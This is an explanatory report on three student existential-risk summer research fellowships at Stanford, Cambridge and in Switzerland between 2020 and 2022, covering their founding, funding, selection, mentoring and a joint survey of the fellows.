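# Existential-risk summer research fellowships at Stanford, Cambridge and in Switzerland, 2020–2022

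## What were the three fellowships, and how did they begin?

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) and the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI, from CH, Switzerland's country code) ran paid summer research programs for students and early-career researchers between 2020 and 2022. Each fellow spent six to ten weeks on one research project, mentored by a more experienced researcher. The projects concerned threats to humanity's survival, chiefly advanced artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. SERI began in 2020 and the other two in 2021. By 2022 they were the three largest initiatives of their kind, with 78 fellows between them.

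### The ideas behind the programs

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In its *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program*, SERI told applicants that a project had to help prevent a catastrophe on the scale of civilization. It would consider a study of the worst that solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) might do, but not a study of how climate change affects health in California.

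According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), the founders of SERI did not count COVID-19 as an existential risk, because it was unlikely to change humanity's long-term course. They had in mind disasters with "no hope of recovery". SERI called its subject both "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", using the terms more or less interchangeably. Other writers use the second term more broadly, to include disasters that humanity could survive and recover from.

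Much of the motivation for all three programs came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Its student groups encourage members to choose careers on that basis. Many people in the movement also hold that the long-term future matters enormously, a view known as longtermism, which easily leads to concern about extinction. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who led the Stanford group, told The Stanford Daily roughly that people who want the future to go well will want to prevent the catastrophes that would end it.

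AI projects came in two broad kinds. AI alignment is technical or conceptual research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. AI governance is research on the laws, institutions and incentives under which people develop and use AI. SERI divided its reading suggestions for applicants in the same way, but called the technical side "design". For design, it suggested papers from companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and for governance, it pointed applicants to two policy research groups, GovAI and CSET.

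SERI's 2021 list of featured projects, *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship*, includes one fellow's work on multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring what several agents want from their behavior, and another's study of China's "national-team" approach to AI policy. The label "AI safety" often covered both technical and policy work, so a fellow in an AI safety stream was not necessarily working on alignment.

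Alignment is an existential question because of the worry that humanity could lose control to AI. CERI's organizers told applicants in *Introduction to the CERI Summer Research Fellowship* that machines more intelligent than people could leave humanity as the "second species", no longer making the main decisions about its own future, and that keeping control might take a large effort well in advance.

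### Stanford: a course, a student group and a funder

SERI grew out of an undergraduate course. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist at Stanford's School of Medicine, wrote to Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, to ask whether he would like to teach a class on preventing human extinction. Edwards, who had just accepted a job at Stanford and had not yet moved there, said yes immediately. The subject was related to his earlier work, since he had spent thirty years working on climate change and before that had studied the role of computers in nuclear war.

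They first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in the spring of 2019, and by its second year it had about 100 students. The course covered climate change, nuclear war, uncontrollable AI, and plagues, both natural and artificial. The summer programs later grouped their projects under nearly the same cause areas, or categories of risk.

Meanwhile, Stanford's effective altruism group was growing from almost nothing. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization within the movement, that he found the early meetings intimidating and stayed on the edge of the group for about three years. He began running it in September 2019, with a grant that paid him for 20 hours of organizing a week. Until then, he wrote in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), the group had effectively one organizer, a weekly discussion that few people attended, and occasional talks.

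It is less clear who first brought the professors, the students and the money together. Luby recalled that someone from the student group, "maybe Kuhan", contacted him and Edwards, and that Open Philanthropy also got in touch. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism. The Stanford Daily later corrected its article to say that Jeyapragasan had not connected the two professors to the funding. The dates also suggest that the funder was involved early. In December 2019, five months before SERI launched, Open Philanthropy was already giving support, according to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* (2021), a grant notice from its partner foundation, Good Ventures.

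The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative launched on 15 May 2020, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Luby and Edwards became co-directors. The initiative was part of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation and also drew on the university's global health program and its program in science, technology and society. The organizers planned to support 10 to 20 undergraduate projects in the first summer, and Jeyapragasan helped design the program.

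Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation written for donors, traces SERI to the collaboration between Luby and Edwards. Jeyapragasan counts it among the student group's achievements, and adds that it would have been impossible without the faculty directors and Open Philanthropy. The two accounts differ in emphasis but are compatible. The professors gave SERI a course and a home inside the university, and by Jeyapragasan's account the students started and ran most of what it did.

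### The gap in 2021

Before SERI, students who wanted to spend a summer working on existential risk had few options. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research center at Cambridge, offered four paid positions in the summer of 2019, according to its notice, *Summer Research Internship (deadline passed)*. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied humanity's long-term prospects, ran a summer research fellowship that was the nearest thing to a model for the new programs, but did not open it in 2021.

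SERI made up for much of FHI's absence. In April 2021 it opened its program, previously only for Stanford students, to applicants anywhere in the world. The internship ran online for 10 weeks, and FHI researchers helped to run it. Jeyapragasan said it had 70 people, several times what SERI had planned for its first summer. He estimated that SERI was running a large majority of that year's internships worldwide on existential risk and the long-term future, and acknowledged that this was partly because of FHI's absence. SERI's growth between 2020 and 2021 is therefore poor evidence of how much the total number of places rose, since some of the 70 would presumably have applied to Oxford in an ordinary year.

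The gap also helped the Swiss program get started. In the *May 2021* grant report of the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grant fund, guest manager Ozzie Gooen wrote that FHI's program had been quite good but smaller than ideal. This made him more optimistic about funding another.

### Cambridge and Switzerland follow

CERI began in April 2021 as a project at the University of Cambridge, according to *Announcing ERA*, the notice of the fellowship's later move to a separate organization. Jeyapragasan said SERI inspired it. The EA Forum's entry on the Cambridge initiative describes a network of academics and students, but Nandini Shiralkar alone founded the summer fellowship. She told Trinity College Cambridge, in *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship*, that people thinking about global risks tend to leave out the extreme cases in which all of humanity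 is at stake. She thought even a small chance of such an outcome was reason enough for somebody to work on it.

Very little information is available about CERI's first cohort, in 2021. A remark that CERI paid its fellows much more in 2022 than in the previous year confirms that the cohort existed. *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (Shiralkar, 2023) gives a total of more than 60 fellows by the end of summer 2023. Since 24 of those were in the 2022 cohort, at least 37 were in the 2021 and 2023 cohorts combined, but the number in each is unknown.

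Naomi Nederlof started CHERI, also in 2021, with a plan for up to 10 students at Swiss universities to do six weeks of research. Gooen thought the proposal was safe in that the program was small and the local organizers had run events before without notable problems. He thought it was risky because they still needed more advisors and he could not tell how many promising students in Switzerland would stay rather than go to SERI or another competitive program abroad.

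The evidence best supports describing CHERI as a national program whose first organizer worked from Geneva, although some accounts place it in Zurich. The EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative* describes it as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, the national organization. In the grant report, Gooen introduced Nederlof as a member of EA Geneva, the city's effective altruism group, and based his assessment largely on that group's record and connections. At least in 2022, fellows did not need to live in any one city, since the program required only a week and a weekend together in person.

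### The three summers, year by year

| Year | Program | Length | Format | Fellows | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | SERI | No record found | No record found | 10–20 projects planned | Stanford undergraduates |
| 2021 | SERI | 10 weeks | Online | About 70 | Applicants worldwide |
| 2021 | CERI | No record found | No record found | No record found | No record found |
| 2021 | CHERI | 6 weeks planned | No record found | Up to 10 planned | Undergraduate and graduate students in Switzerland |
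| 2022 | SERI | 10 weeks | In person in Berkeley, or remote | 33 | Mainly students, but open to anyone; international applicants remote only |
| 2022 | CERI | 10 weeks | In person in Cambridge | 24 | Aspiring researchers, including undergraduates |
| 2022 | CHERI | 8 weeks | Partly in person | 21 | No record found |

SERI moved its summer program to Berkeley in 2022. Its organizers wrote in *Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* (2022) that they could not help with visas, so applicants from abroad could join only remotely. The organizers reported 33 participants, 12 in person and 21 remote. Another entry in the program details they supplied lists 11 in person and 17 remote, which would make 28. Some of those details were plans from the start of the summer.

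### What evidence survives

What is known about how the programs worked comes from three kinds of record. Grant reports are the most reliable on money and dates. They also give some of the funders' reasoning, and the Long-Term Future Fund was unusually open about its doubts. But funders write these reports when they make the grants, so the 2021 report on CHERI records what Nederlof planned to do. Gooen wrote that he expected to learn over the following months who the students were and what they produced.

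Project lists are closer to the work itself, but they are uneven. SERI's 2021 list features nine projects from a summer with about 70 participants. Its title refers to undergraduates, so the nine may be only a selection from one part of the program, and organizers tend to feature good projects. SERI's website also has an archive of featured projects from 2020, in the menu beside its *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference*. For Cambridge, *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* (Aldred, 2022) collects the talks from the event that closed the 2022 fellowship on 5 September.

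The third record is the joint survey of summer 2022, the only attempt to ask fellows of all three programs the same questions. The EA Forum lists its results under the author's pseudonym, L Rudolf L, with the date 26 September 2022. The author and Nederlof came up with the idea while talking at an effective altruism conference in London. Representatives of the three initiatives proposed hypotheses to test, then met to agree on the survey questions.

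Fellows received three questionnaires, at the start, middle and end of the summer. The organizers worried that fellows would be less candid if they could be identified. A fellow's program, cause area and gender were often enough to identify them, particularly if the fellow was a woman or worked on one of the less popular risks. So each fellow made up an anonymous code, either by scrambling personal details in a way that was hard to reverse or by picking a random number and keeping it. Fellows entered the code on every questionnaire but gave their program, cause area and gender only on the last.

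This protected the fellows but greatly reduced the usable data. An answer from June or July could be traced to Stanford, Cambridge or Switzerland only if the same person also completed the final questionnaire and entered the same code again. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one questionnaire and 50 answered the last. The author could link 29 of those 50 to an answer in the middle survey and 25 to an answer in the first. Only 20 fellows completed all three. Twice, a pair of fellows came up with identical codes, so the author discarded four sets of answers.

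Any comparison of the same fellow before and after the summer therefore rests on at most 25 people, about a third of the total and an average of about eight per program. In groups that small, two or three unusual fellows can noticeably shift a program's average. The 50 final responses are a better basis for questions about the summer as a whole, such as how useful a mentor was, provided that the 28 fellows who did not respond were similar to the rest. There is no way to check this, and fellows who had lost interest in the program might well have been less likely to respond.

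Fellows answered several questions in their own words, and the author alone sorted those answers into categories. The write-up disclosed that the author had been involved with CERI since September 2021 and had helped design its application process, but had not helped run the summer program. This involvement matters most where the results favor Cambridge over the other two.

A larger problem was that the survey included only people who had won a place. They could say what they would have done without the program, but even with a perfect response rate, there would have been no rejected applicants to compare them with.

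## How were the places funded and filled?

Open Philanthropy paid for SERI's first summer. According to The Stanford Daily, it agreed to fund between 10 and 20 undergraduate projects with stipends of $7,500 each, a total of $75,000 to $150,000. Far more students applied than this would cover. Jeyapragasan was amazed to receive scores of detailed applications, most often about climate change, and accepting them all would have cost millions of dollars. Scores of applications are hard to reconcile with a cost of millions, because $1 million would have paid for 133 stipends. Either there were hundreds of applicants or the projects needed much more than a stipend. SERI invited students it could not fund to do part-time projects or attend its talks.

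### How Stanford's funding grew

A much larger grant followed in January 2021, when Open Philanthropy gave SERI $1.5 million over two years for student education about global catastrophic risks, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Luby and Edwards planned to spend it on student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support, so only part of it can have reached summer fellows.

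A grant for stipends alone followed a few months later. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* gives the amount as $210,000 and the date as May 2021, while Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*, the notice of the following year's grant, dates it to March. At the 2020 rate of $7,500 each, $210,000 would cover exactly 28 stipends. SERI had about 70 people that summer, and paying all of them at that rate would have cost $525,000. The difference could have come from the $1.5 million or from SERI's other donors, or some of the 70 may have received less than $7,500, or nothing.

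In June 2022, the month that summer's program began, Open Philanthropy gave another $400,000. Thirty-three stipends of $7,500 would have used $247,500 of that, leaving about $150,000 for everything else, including travel and housing for the fellows who came to Berkeley.

Open Philanthropy paid both of these summer grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) rather than to Stanford. BERI is a charity that helps university research groups with practical work and pays for things that universities tend not to fund. Ozzie Gooen, who assessed SERI for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought the funding mattered more than the practical help. He wrote that the most prestigious universities sometimes seem to have the most restrictive funding policies. He had used BERI to pay contractors on his own project, Foretold.io, and was confident he could not have done so otherwise.

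Open Philanthropy saw BERI in much the same way. A later grant notice, which Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program* reproduces, describes BERI's services as difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels. In 2021 SERI wanted to support dozens of people around the world, many with no connection to Stanford. A university payroll office may have struggled with that, though this is a guess about SERI's particular difficulty.

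### Did more funders mean more independent judgment?

Gooen's fund gave SERI $60,000 in spring 2021, again through BERI. The money was for about a year of stipends and support for researchers, along with seed grants for graduate students, a spring conference, future courses and some of BERI's running costs.

SERI already had Open Philanthropy's support, but Gooen explained that both Open Philanthropy and BERI wanted it to have a wider range of funders. He saw a risk that the Long-Term Future Fund could simply defer to Open Philanthropy about which groups deserved money, giving SERI a second source of income without a second assessment of its work.

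Gooen was also generally reluctant to make small grants to large organizations. A project with a $4 million budget might take more than 60 hours to assess even if it asked for only $20,000, and a grant that small would give the fund little influence over how the organization spent the rest. He decided that SERI was still small enough for the grant to make sense. He contacted a few people close to Stanford's effective altruism community, who gave SERI glowing reviews, and called the grant "a fairly easy bet". These people may have been inclined to favor the group, but Gooen also pointed to its record and its senior mentors.

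Another source of money was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grants on behalf of wealthy donors. Its *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $333,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $14,000 from Jed McCaleb, both technology entrepreneurs, for BERI's collaboration with SERI. Six recommenders each estimated how much good additional money would do at each organization. The donors then decided how far to defer to each recommender, and a computer program combined these judgments.

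The system favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so SERI could be on the list without all six recommenders admiring it. Some of the listed grants might also never have been made. The EA Forum put the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total support for SERI at $125,000 as of June 2022, compared with $347,000 on the list, but the Forum's figure may count a different grant.

These funders had ties to one another. Oliver Habryka helped run the Long-Term Future Fund and was also one of the six recommenders. In the same round, Tallinn gave the Long-Term Future Fund $675,000. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, worked for Open Philanthropy, although she stressed that she wrote her grant reports in a personal capacity. More than one person examined SERI, and Gooen at least considered the question for himself. But they belonged to a small circle with similar ideas about which risks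 mattered, so their agreement is weaker evidence of SERI's quality than agreement among the same number of independent funders would be.

### Small first grants in Switzerland and Cambridge

CHERI started on a far smaller budget. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Naomi Nederlof $34,064 for up to 10 students for six weeks. If all 10 took part, that was about $3,400 each, or $570 a week. Students may have received a different amount, since the fund said only that the grant would help with stipends.

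Gooen had doubts about the untested plan and the supply of good students, but he also had a broader reason for interest in Switzerland. EA Geneva had introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to longtermism, and they typically left, largely because the organizations that would employ them were elsewhere. Summer research projects of this kind often did not seem directly useful to him, but he thought they could be early signs of better work to come. If the program succeeded and people could copy it in other cities with strong effective altruism groups, he thought the result "could be terrific".

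The worry about students proved misplaced, at least about their numbers. Other summer programs filled up and referred four students to CHERI, which told the students it could take them but might not be able to pay them. The Long-Term Future Fund provided $11,094 for the four, covering stipends, working hours and retreat costs. In the fund's next report, *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, Bergal explained the grant. With Oxford's program closed that summer, Bergal thought there might be too few places for people who could turn out to be very strong researchers.

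She was unsure how good CHERI was because it was so new, but she thought a fairly structured research setting could be enough to help some students learn and become more involved in longtermism. She also thought an unhealthy dynamic could develop if only some students in the cohort had stipends. This concern applied to the rest of the cohort as much as to the four students, and it did not depend on how good the program was.

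With both grants, CHERI had $45,158 for up to 14 students. It originally targeted students in Switzerland and Swiss students abroad, but seems to have opened to candidates from elsewhere in Europe once the demand became clear.

Cambridge's first summer cost about the same. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that pays for projects to support the movement, gave $50,450 to EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, for CERI's 2021 fellowship. *May-August 2021*, the fund's report by Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, describes that little-documented summer as an eight-week program with ten fellows. Shiralkar gives a total of more than 60 fellows by 2023, and 24 of them took part in 2022, so the third cohort must have had at least 27.

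The fund based its decision partly on similar programs that FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism had run in earlier years. It thought such programs were a good way for people to learn effective altruist thinking and find out whether research suited them. Buck Shlegeris, who evaluated the grant and was not part of the program, wrote after the summer that the program had gone well, judging by survey data, which he did not publish, and his "rough sense of the fellows".

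The Infrastructure Fund approved 71% of the applications it seriously considered in summer 2021, and its managers suspected that good project ideas and people to carry them out were scarcer than money. This helps explain how students with little experience of running such programs could start them within months.

### Open Philanthropy comes to Cambridge

CERI's budget grew about tenfold in a year. Open Philanthropy gave it $509,543 for a summer research program, an award that Good Ventures' grants database dates to March 2022. The EA Forum puts Open Philanthropy's support higher, at nearly $750,000 as of July 2022. There may have been another grant of around $240,000, but Open Philanthropy mentioned only the March award as earlier support in its notice of a later grant to CERI's successor. Neither total gives a reliable cost per fellow, since the money may have covered preparations for later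 cohorts as well as the summer of 2022.

The change of funder fitted a policy that the Infrastructure Fund had adopted in 2021. By default, it would not support organizations that already had money from Open Philanthropy and planned to ask for more. Its managers wanted to avoid duplicating work, and they worried that two funders acting separately could give a project more than either intended. They accepted that organizations with large budgets would ideally have several funders, each paying a fair share. The Long-Term Future Fund had given more weight to having several funders when it supported SERI a few months earlier.

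Open Philanthropy described what the money was for in its short notices, but gave little explanation of why it chose these programs. The CERI grant came from a call for outreach projects that would enlarge the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future. The database lists the grant under global catastrophic risks, although it has a separate heading for risks from advanced AI. SERI's $1.5 million was for education. The funders were mainly paying to bring people into a field that included AI alignment, so a summer that produced no useful research could still have been a success by their standards if it led a fellow to a suitable career.

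Open Philanthropy later funded the Swiss program, CHERI, as well, with two grants totaling $286,500. Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)* dates this support to May 2023. It is unclear who paid for CHERI's second summer, in 2022.

### What fellows earned in 2022

By 2022 the three programs paid almost the same cash wage. CHERI had planned to pay less but raised its stipend considerably to match the other two.

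| Program | Stipend | Length | Pay per week | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERI | $7,500 | 10 weeks | $750 | Travel and housing for in-person fellows |
| CHERI | CHF 6,000 (about $6,000) | 8 weeks | About $750 | Travel and housing for in-person events |
| CERI | £5,600 (about $7,060) | 10 weeks | About $706 | Travel, housing and food |

The figure for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) is slightly lower partly because of exchange rates. When CERI advertised the fellowship in the spring, it converted the same £5,600 to about $7,400, or $740 a week.

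Housing and food made a much larger difference. Cambridge fellows lived in a college for free and had their meals and travel paid for, so they could save most of their stipend. SERI housed the fellows who came to Berkeley, but most of its fellows were remote and had to cover their own rent and food out of $750 a week. How much they had left depended heavily on whether they lived with their parents or rented in an expensive city.

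All but two of the fellows who answered the joint survey's question about pay were happy with it, and many said it was more than sufficient or more than they had expected. CERI's fellows had particular reason to be pleased, since the program's whole grant for 2021 had been only about $5,000 per fellow.

### How the programs chose

SERI's first applicants, in 2020, had to find a mentor and write a project proposal before applying. This tested their initiative and gave the organizers something concrete to judge. It presumably also favored students who already knew a professor willing to supervise them, and subjects that Stanford's faculty already studied, which may be one reason so many proposals were about climate change.

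By 2022 SERI had dropped both requirements. Applicants wrote short answers to questions instead of a project proposal. A program coordinator and the manager for the relevant cause area read the answers, and the manager then interviewed the more promising candidates. SERI arranged mentors for those it accepted. Students without contacts in the field or a settled project idea could now apply, but the organizers had less evidence of how they would use the ten weeks.

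CHERI took a middle course, requiring applicants to show they could think of something worth studying but not to commit to it. In the first round, they could submit either a one-page project or five research questions they might pursue. The second round consisted of an interview and a questionnaire that included a short essay and was meant to assess the quality of their reasoning.

CERI, in Cambridge, asked for the most writing, with an essay component that took about two hours. Two people, including the lead for the cause area, assessed each application blind, and candidates who did well went on to a short interview. The criteria in the call for applications were the ability to contribute to the community of existential-risk researchers and motivation to reduce the risks. Applicants did not need a finished proposal here either, because the organizers worked with successful applicants to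 develop their projects.

Assessors can learn more from a long essay than from a few short answers, and a second reader reduces the influence of one person's tastes. But a long essay also takes applicants a lot of time. If all of CERI's applicants spent two hours on the essay, they spent about 1,300 hours in total, or 54 hours for every place on the program.

### How hard it was to get in

CERI was the most selective of the three in 2022, with 24 fellows from about 650 applications, or just under 4%. SERI had 33 fellows from about 325 applications (10%), and CHERI had 21 from about 80 (26%). These rates count people who took part, so the share who received an offer may have been somewhat higher. SERI's other count implies only 28 fellows, which would lower its rate to just under 9%.

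The three programs together received about 1,055 applications for 78 places, or more than 13 per place. Many students probably applied to more than one program, so the programs turned away fewer people than applications. Even so, the shortage that Bergal had suspected in 2021 evidently continued.

The acceptance rates depend just as much on how widely each program advertised and what it offered as on the fellows' ability, so they are not a reliable ranking of ability. An advertisement that attracted several hundred unsuitable applicants, for example, would make a program look more selective without improving the cohort. All three programs advertised through effective altruism channels, such as Slack groups, conferences or the EA Forum. CERI also spent about £500 on LinkedIn and Facebook advertisements, and it offered a summer in a Cambridge college with free food. SERI could not help with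 visas, so a student from abroad who wanted to work alongside other fellows had a strong reason to prefer Cambridge.

### Who got the places

CHERI deliberately gave some places to people who knew little about existential risk or effective altruism. Nederlof described them as possible "high-risk/high-reward" applicants. Someone already committed to the field had a good chance of getting into a similar program, so CHERI's offer might change little for them. A newcomer might lose interest after eight weeks, but might also start a career they would otherwise never have had. Most applicants unfamiliar with the field found CHERI through Swiss university newsletters, which reached students that effective altruism's own channels would have missed.

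CERI's criteria, by contrast, favored people who had already read and thought about existential risk, since they could more easily show that they were motivated to reduce it. Its organizers acknowledged that, with so many applicants for so few places, they might have filtered for earlier involvement more heavily than a smaller program would. A University of Chicago fellowship that summer advertised only to the university's own students, and about two-thirds of its fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk.

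Either approach is defensible. A committed student may produce better research in ten weeks and is more likely to continue, while the program could make more of a difference to a newcomer. The choice also makes the three programs harder to compare, because CHERI's fellows already differed from the others before the summer started. If their career plans changed more than those of fellows elsewhere, the cause could be whom CHERI selected rather than what it did with them.

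Men took most of the places. In the joint survey, women made up 14% to 30% of fellows, depending on the program. CERI seems to have done best at recruiting women and SERI worst, and the imbalance looked especially severe in technical AI safety. The survey's author warned against reading too much into these last comparisons, because the numbers were small and some fellows had not responded. If the 50 fellows who completed the final questionnaire were spread evenly across the programs, one more woman would raise a program's share by about six percentage points.

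Without the same figures for applicants, it is impossible to tell whether few women applied or the programs accepted them less often than men. Wider advertising might help if few women applied, while a lower acceptance rate would call for a closer look at the essays and interviews.

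## How were fellows mentored, and how much did working in person matter?

By 2022 all three programs arranged mentors for the students they accepted, but they went about it in different ways.

### How the programs found mentors

At SERI, the manager for each cause area matched fellows with mentors. The organizers said the process varied widely between fellows and only sometimes started from the project a fellow wanted to do. CHERI's team matched students based on their preferences and the researchers the team already knew. A new program could easily have too few such contacts. Gooen's concern in 2021 that CHERI had too few advisors was mainly about mentors.

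CERI's cause-area leads matched fellows with mentors before the summer began. They considered each fellow's project idea and the type of mentoring that would help them most in the long run. Researchers could volunteer without commitment through CERI's *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship*. CERI promised to send them a list of fellows with similar interests and let them choose whom to mentor. It also asked whether they had projects they lacked time for or wanted research assistants for, so a fellow could end up working on a mentor's idea.

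CERI offered its mentors £40 an hour. An hour a week for ten weeks would have cost £400, a fourteenth of a fellow's stipend. Time spent reading drafts would have added to this, but mentoring was probably one of the smaller costs of the summer. It is unclear whether SERI and CHERI paid their mentors.

CERI's "misc and meta" stream took projects outside the four main risks, such as the governance of space. Unlike other applicants, those applying to this stream had to name at least one possible mentor themselves, because CERI was much less likely to have the right person for an unusual project (Aldred, 2022, *Miscellaneous & Meta X-Risk Overview*). For the other streams, it already had a pool of mentors and could look for a match while it evaluated applications.

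### Who the mentors were

Aldred's list of talks from CERI's closing symposium names 25 different mentors for 19 projects. Most projects had one mentor, but six had two or three, including all three projects in the misc and meta stream, perhaps because the applicants had suggested several people.

The mentors ranged from doctoral students to established academics and staff at policy organizations. Lauro Langosco, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, mentored Alexander Davies on surprising ways neural networks generalize from their training. Somsubhro Bagchi studied how developers of large AI models and the companies that deploy them should share the burden of complying with the European Union's AI Act. His mentor, Risto Uuk, worked on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

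Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney worked together on DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, which someone could misuse to recreate a virus such as smallpox. They examined whether existing guidance on screening for dangerous sequences was technically feasible, comparing checks against a list of known sequences with machine-learning methods that predict what a sequence does. One of their two mentors was Lalitha Sundaram of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER, the pair produced a policy briefing and were preparing an academic review paper. Other CSER researchers and affiliates mentored projects on state surveillance and on machine learning in nuclear command, so CERI had specialist mentors in its own city.

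The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative promised applicants weekly mentorship. The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which took over the Cambridge fellowship in 2023, now describes the mentorship in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as a weekly, hour-long call. The mentor comments on the fellow's research, suggests reading and may introduce the fellow to collaborators. SERI also promised weekly advising in its 2026 program, from a faculty member, postdoctoral researcher or industry expert, so weekly meetings were probably normal there in 2022 too. It is hard to know how reliably mentors at any of the programs kept to the schedule.

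### Whose idea was the project?

In the middle questionnaire of the joint survey, fellows divided the credit for their project idea among themselves, their mentor and anyone else. Nearly all SERI respondents gave themselves less than half the credit, while most CERI respondents gave themselves more than half. A clear minority of fellows got most of their idea from someone other than their mentor.

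The application process explains the gap better than people's tendency to overestimate their own contribution to shared work, which should have affected both programs. SERI's short application let a fellow arrive without a project, whereas CERI's long essay pushed applicants to think about one early.

Moritz von Knebel, one of CERI's 2022 fellows, wrote in a comment on *Announcing ERA* that while applying, he spent quite a few hours going through research agendas to make sure his project would fill a gap and was not just a pet interest. He thought he would have found the time well spent even if CERI had rejected him, but admitted he might be biased. Another commenter was less convinced. She knew people who had spent more than five hours on applications to these fellowships and were frustrated to get no feedback on what had been missing.

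A project idea from a mentor can be as good for the fellow as one of their own. An experienced researcher is more likely to know which questions are open and which a student can answer in ten weeks. A fellow who chooses the question gets practice at a harder part of research, but may choose badly. Mentor ratings give no reason to prefer either approach. Fellows from both SERI and CERI were overrepresented among those who gave their mentor 10 out of 10 for both usefulness and friendliness, even though their ideas came from different sources.

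CHERI's averages were slightly lower on both questions, and its fellows' ratings varied widely. Its smaller network may have made good matches harder to find. But with so few respondents, two or three poor matches could also have produced the difference.

Almost everyone found their mentor pleasant to deal with. Ratings of mentors' usefulness clustered around two separate values, with fewer in between. There may have been two groups of mentors, some who helped a great deal and some who did not, or the question may have been confusing. The survey's author had labeled the bottom of the scale "not very useful" and later called this euphemism a mistake. A fellow who read the label closely might have given a mildly disappointing mentor a 1, while another who assumed that 1 meant useless might have given the same mentor a 4. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, but most fellows seemed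 to find their mentors useful.

### What the organizers told fellows about research

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) wrote detailed advice for students with little research experience. In its guide for applicants, apparently from 2021, it asked for a proposal of under 500 words. Applicants had to state a research question, a method, an argument that the project would help reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and their main doubts about it. They could discuss their ideas with the organizers at office hours before applying.

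SERI's guide gave examples of good and bad proposals. In ten weeks, a fellow could build toy models of how states bargain in a crisis, to look for ways of preventing rapid escalation, but could not work out which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics. Proposing to answer a question using "my studies of economics" did not count as describing a method. SERI also rejected simply asking which institutions would better represent future generations, because several papers had already answered that question. Von Knebel's project at CERI a year later was on much the same subject, but he planned to compare cases of good and bad practice, which SERI's guide allowed if the applicant could show what the project would add.

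The most demanding advice was about usefulness. SERI told applicants that a project could be relevant to existential risk but unlikely to reduce it. It asked them to consider who would make better decisions because of the findings, and how the research would reach those people. These are hard questions for an undergraduate, and many academic researchers would struggle to answer them about their own work.

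In 2022 an organizer who co-led CERI and ran SERI's nuclear-risk stream published the comments to fellows that kept coming up during the summer. One fellow hoped to reduce hostility between two parties. The organizer asked what would have to happen immediately before peace improved, who would do it, and how the research would lead them to do it. Another fellow had overlooked some obvious objections, so the organizer suggested setting a timer for five minutes and listing counterarguments without trying to answer them. The organizer also advised fellows to commit to a conclusion, put it at the top, and replace words like "likely" with a percentage.

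The organizer thought junior researchers were more likely to read for too long than to start writing too early. People find out what they still need to look up by writing, and much of what they read beforehand turns out to be irrelevant. But the organizer accepted that reading for a long time might be best for someone who mainly wanted to learn, and that a fellow could reasonably treat a project mainly as preparation for later work.

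A reader of the post took this further, arguing that beginners who try hard to have a direct impact are drawn to enormous, badly defined problems, then get stuck and produce nothing, and that easier, less important questions might serve them better. This goes against the emphasis of SERI's guide, which required every project to have a credible path to reducing the risk of catastrophe. The reader's argument is fairly persuasive for CERI, which Aldred wrote put more weight on training its fellows than on the direct effect of what they wrote over the summer.

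The organizer told fellows to leave out bibliographies, use bullet points, and make up a workable definition if they could not quickly find one. This advice was sensible for most CERI projects, which were supposed to end in a post on the EA Forum or a document for a decision-maker in the effective altruism movement. A fellow who went on to a doctorate would have had to drop some of these habits.

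### A summer at each program

SERI's 2022 program ran from 13 June to 19 August. The organizers planned to bring the Berkeley and remote fellows together in person for one week at the end of July. Some fellows must have missed it, because they said in the joint survey that they had been remote for the whole program.

CHERI's program opened on 4 July with a week together and closed in late August with a weekend together. In between, CHERI held two optional "coworkathons", where fellows could work together, and a small group arranged to stay in the same place for a while.

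At CERI, fellows lived together in Emmanuel College from 4 July to 9 September and had desks in an office in central Cambridge. CERI expected about ten of them to work on AI safety, close enough to each other to share ideas and talk through errors in their code. It also advertised trips to Oxford and London and discussions with experts. Fellows presented their projects at the symposium four days before the program ended, and CERI put most of the talks on YouTube. It left some out for reasons including the risk that someone could use the information in them to do harm.

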